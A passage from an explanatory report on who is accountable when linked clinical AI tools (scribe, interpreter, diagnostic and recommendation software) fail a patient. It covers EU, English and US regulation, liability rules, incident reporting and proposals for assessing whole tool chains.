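Mrs Pardo's diagnostic model would be a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The regulation normally requires software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment to be approved by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. If a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connection. A company that sells several devices together as a system must also verify that they are compatible.

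Both duties depend on what someone intends or sells. A vendor that names no partner products has less to prove about combinations, and a hospital that links tools for its own patients is not selling a system. A chain of tools that a hospital assembles for itself can therefore fall outside both duties.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need a notified body. It divides them among three parties:

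- The *provider*, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, document how it interacts with other software, and monitor it after sale. Where relevant, that monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems.
- The *component supplier*, which provides a model or tool for the system, must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts some free and open-source suppliers.
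- The *deployer*, here the hospital, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. It must also make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

The deployer's duty over input data comes closest to covering Mrs Pardo's problem. A hospital that feeds a scribe's notes into a diagnostic model arguably controls that input, so it would have to ask whether the notes suit the model. A hospital that substantially changes a system, or gives it a new high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Connecting two products according to their instructions would probably not make the hospital a provider. The supplier's duty does not apply between the scribe's vendor and the diagnostic model's developer, because neither supplied a part to the other.

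These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards were late and lists the new dates.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date | In Mrs Pardo's chain |
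|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Telephone triage, if it counts as emergency triage |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Diagnostic model and recommendation tool |

For eight months, then, the first tool in the chain could be subject to the Act's high-risk duties while the tools that diagnose and propose treatment are not. The European Parliament also records a narrower definition of "safety component", one of the ways AI inside a product becomes high-risk. The narrower definition matters less for the diagnostic model, which is itself a device.

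### England's rule for local installation

England has two legally binding clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. The manufacturer and that organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case, and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

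The second standard matters most for a chain because the clinic can know which interpreter service, record system or diagnostic model it will connect to its scribe, and the manufacturer can't. The clinic's safety officer could enter "interpreter omits part of a question; note records a false denial" in the hazard log, decide that the summary needs a read-back in Spanish, and refuse to go live until the clinic had arranged one. The officer would be doing part of the pathway owner's job proposed in the previous section.

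NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, published in April 2025, applies both standards to these products. It also treats scribes that use generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely medical devices, which must be registered in at least the lowest risk class. Manufacturers generally declare their own compliance for that class. The same scribe could therefore be a medical device in England but an unregulated writing aid in the United States.

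The standards do not guarantee a view of the whole chain. A clinic can meet DCB0160 by writing one safety case for the scribe this year and another for the diagnostic model next year, each treating the other tool as background. The officer may know no more about machine learning than the clinicians, and a small practice may copy most of its assessment from the vendor. The assessment is only as good as its list of hazards, which nobody outside the organisation has to approve before patients depend on the chain.

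### What Mrs Pardo would have to prove

Courts get involved after a patient has been hurt, and they can consider events that no regulator had to review. If Mrs Pardo sued in the United States, state law would apply a different set of rules to each defendant.

She would bring a malpractice claim against the clinician. She would have to show, normally with an expert witness, that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that this caused her injury. The low haemoglobin would help her case. If the hospital employed the clinician, it would usually have to pay for the negligence.

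The hospital itself can also be at fault. Since the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* in 1965, courts in many states have let patients sue a hospital for its own failures of organisation and supervision. The setting that hid the second diagnosis would fit such a claim well.

She would probably sue the vendors under product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. She would have to identify a defect in the software's design or warnings, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In many states, a manufacturer of medical products can also meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. A vendor whose tool never went through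 that process, including one that avoided FDA review altogether, doesn't have this defence.

Each extra link makes causation harder to prove. In a civil case, Mrs Pardo has to show that her account is more likely than not. Suppose she can show with 70% probability that a defect in the scribe produced the false denial, and with 70% probability that a correct note would have stopped the clinician from approving the drug. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is

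0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

which is just under half. Courts usually ask jurors to decide each point separately, so she might still win, but the vendor's lawyers could attack either link. She would also need the chain's logs, which the defendants hold. She can ask the court to order their release, though a court may limit that order, as it did with the source code in the nH Predict lawsuit.

The law is more favorable to the patient if the scribe's vendor and the hospital each argue that the other's fault was enough to cause the harm. Courts in many states reject this excuse, as Thompson does. If either fault alone would have been enough, they treat both as causes.

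A jury would then divide the fault. Suppose her loss is $1 million and the jury assigns 45% to the hospital, 25% to the clinician, 20% to the scribe's vendor and 10% to the interpreting agency. In a state with *joint and several liability*, she could collect the full amount from the hospital, which would have to recover the others' shares from them. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would lose $200,000 if the vendor had gone out of business. Many states mix the two rules. The hospital's contract with the vendor may also require one of them to cover the other's losses.

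No published US decision seems to divide a loss among the makers of linked clinical AI tools. The nearest cases concern ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the parties disputed whether the design of the hospital's ordering software had turned a doctor's request for continuous oxygen monitoring into an order for less monitoring. A trial judge ruled for the software company, but a federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022. The case shows that a court can examine a fault in the handoff between what a doctor meant and what the nurses received. However, it involved one vendor's product, and the appeals court did not decide who was to blame.

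The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would make claims against the vendors easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so tools in the same chain may fall under different rules.

The revised directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into its product or connected it to the product. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with a product when judging whether it is defective. An interpreter is not a product, but a court could presumably ask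 whether a scribe sold for bilingual consultations was safe in that use.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the patient shows that what it would presume is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would address the problem of proving every link, but only in claims against companies that make or sell products. A claim that the clinician was careless or that the hospital chose a bad setting would normally remain under national law.

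### Can incident reports find a fault between tools?

Lawsuits are slow, and most errors never lead to one. Hospitals can learn sooner from reports of errors and near misses. US rules already require manufacturers, and in serious cases hospitals, to report harm from medical devices, but these rules do not cover scribe or coding tools that are not devices. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, also extended its reporting network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

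A network of clinics can detect patterns that one clinic would miss. Suppose a false denial occurs in 1 of every 200 interpreted visits, and staff notice and report one in ten of those. A clinic with 400 interpreted visits a year would file about one report every five years. Fifty such clinics would together file about ten a year, enough for an analyst to see a pattern.

The analyst would see it only if the reports described the same event in the same way. One clinic may report an interpreter's mistake, another a scribe's error and a third a wrong diagnosis, depending on where someone noticed the problem. To identify a fault between tools, a report would need to list each tool and version involved, what each received and passed on, and the first point at which the information was wrong. A busy nurse can't reconstruct that from memory, so the form would have to draw on linked logs. Even good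 reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody reports the visits that went well or the errors nobody noticed.

Routine records of every decision avoid that weakness, as Medicare's WISeR pilot illustrates. In WISeR, AI companies help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments in six states. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that human review raised the total to 84% (Nonalgorithmic). Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). This human step matters a great deal because the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

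The AI may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, and if so, the gap is not an error rate. But the comparison was possible only because someone had recorded each request before and after the human step. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. It did not announce these demands, and hospitals or patients elsewhere could not learn from them until the records came out.

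### Should somebody approve the whole chain?

The case for approving whole chains is that tests of single tools miss failures that arise when the tools are used together. Vendors have good reason to test their own products but little reason to test them with a competitor's. If a hospital needed approval for the combination before using it, someone would have to run interpreted visits through the whole chain and measure what happened to the patients.

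The usual reply is that there are too many combinations. The Emory researchers counted twelve scribes in one record company's marketplace. If a clinic could choose among those twelve, and among five products for each of the other four software tools in Mrs Pardo's chain, the number of possible chains would be

12 × 5⁴ = 7,500

before anyone counted versions, settings or record systems. The frequent updates discussed earlier would make many approvals out of date within weeks. Hospitals might respond by keeping old versions, including ones with known faults. Approval would also favour large companies that sell the whole chain, because they could spread the cost over many customers, and their dominance would mean that one mistake affected more hospitals.

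Regulators could instead approve pairs of tools that exchange information. In Mrs Pardo's chain, the scribe feeds the diagnostic model (60 possible pairs) and the coding tool (another 60), and the diagnostic model feeds the recommendation tool (25). That makes 145 pairs to approve instead of 7,500 chains. But testing the scribe with the diagnostic model on English consultations would not show what happens when an interpreter shortens a question, and approving a pair would not cover a hospital that changed what one tool passes to the other.

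Any approval would also have to define where the chain ends. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital could seek approval for the tools it controls, but not for an insurer's software or for an assistant on Mrs Pardo's own phone that rings the clinic for her. Reid and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives produce new failures once several organisations are involved, so drawing the boundary around a single organisation, which is easiest to regulate, may leave out some of the worst problems.

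A hospital uses only one or a few chains of tools at a time, so a regulator could require it to assess those chains, even though the number of possible combinations is a strong objection to approving them all in advance. The hospital would keep a map of how its tools connect, assess the connections in the setting where they will be used on patients, and repeat the assessment when a connected tool changes. This would extend England's approach from single products to whole pathways. Vendors would have to disclose what inputs their tools need and give notice of updates. The regulator could also require an outside review of chains that could kill a patient before any clinician had a real chance to intervene.

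Small clinics would still struggle with the cost. Clinics that use the same tools could share one assessment, as long as each checked what differed locally, such as how many of its patients need an interpreter. A public body could also run the same difficult simulated visits through popular combinations of tools and publish the results, so that Mrs Pardo's clinic would not have to discover the false denial by itself.
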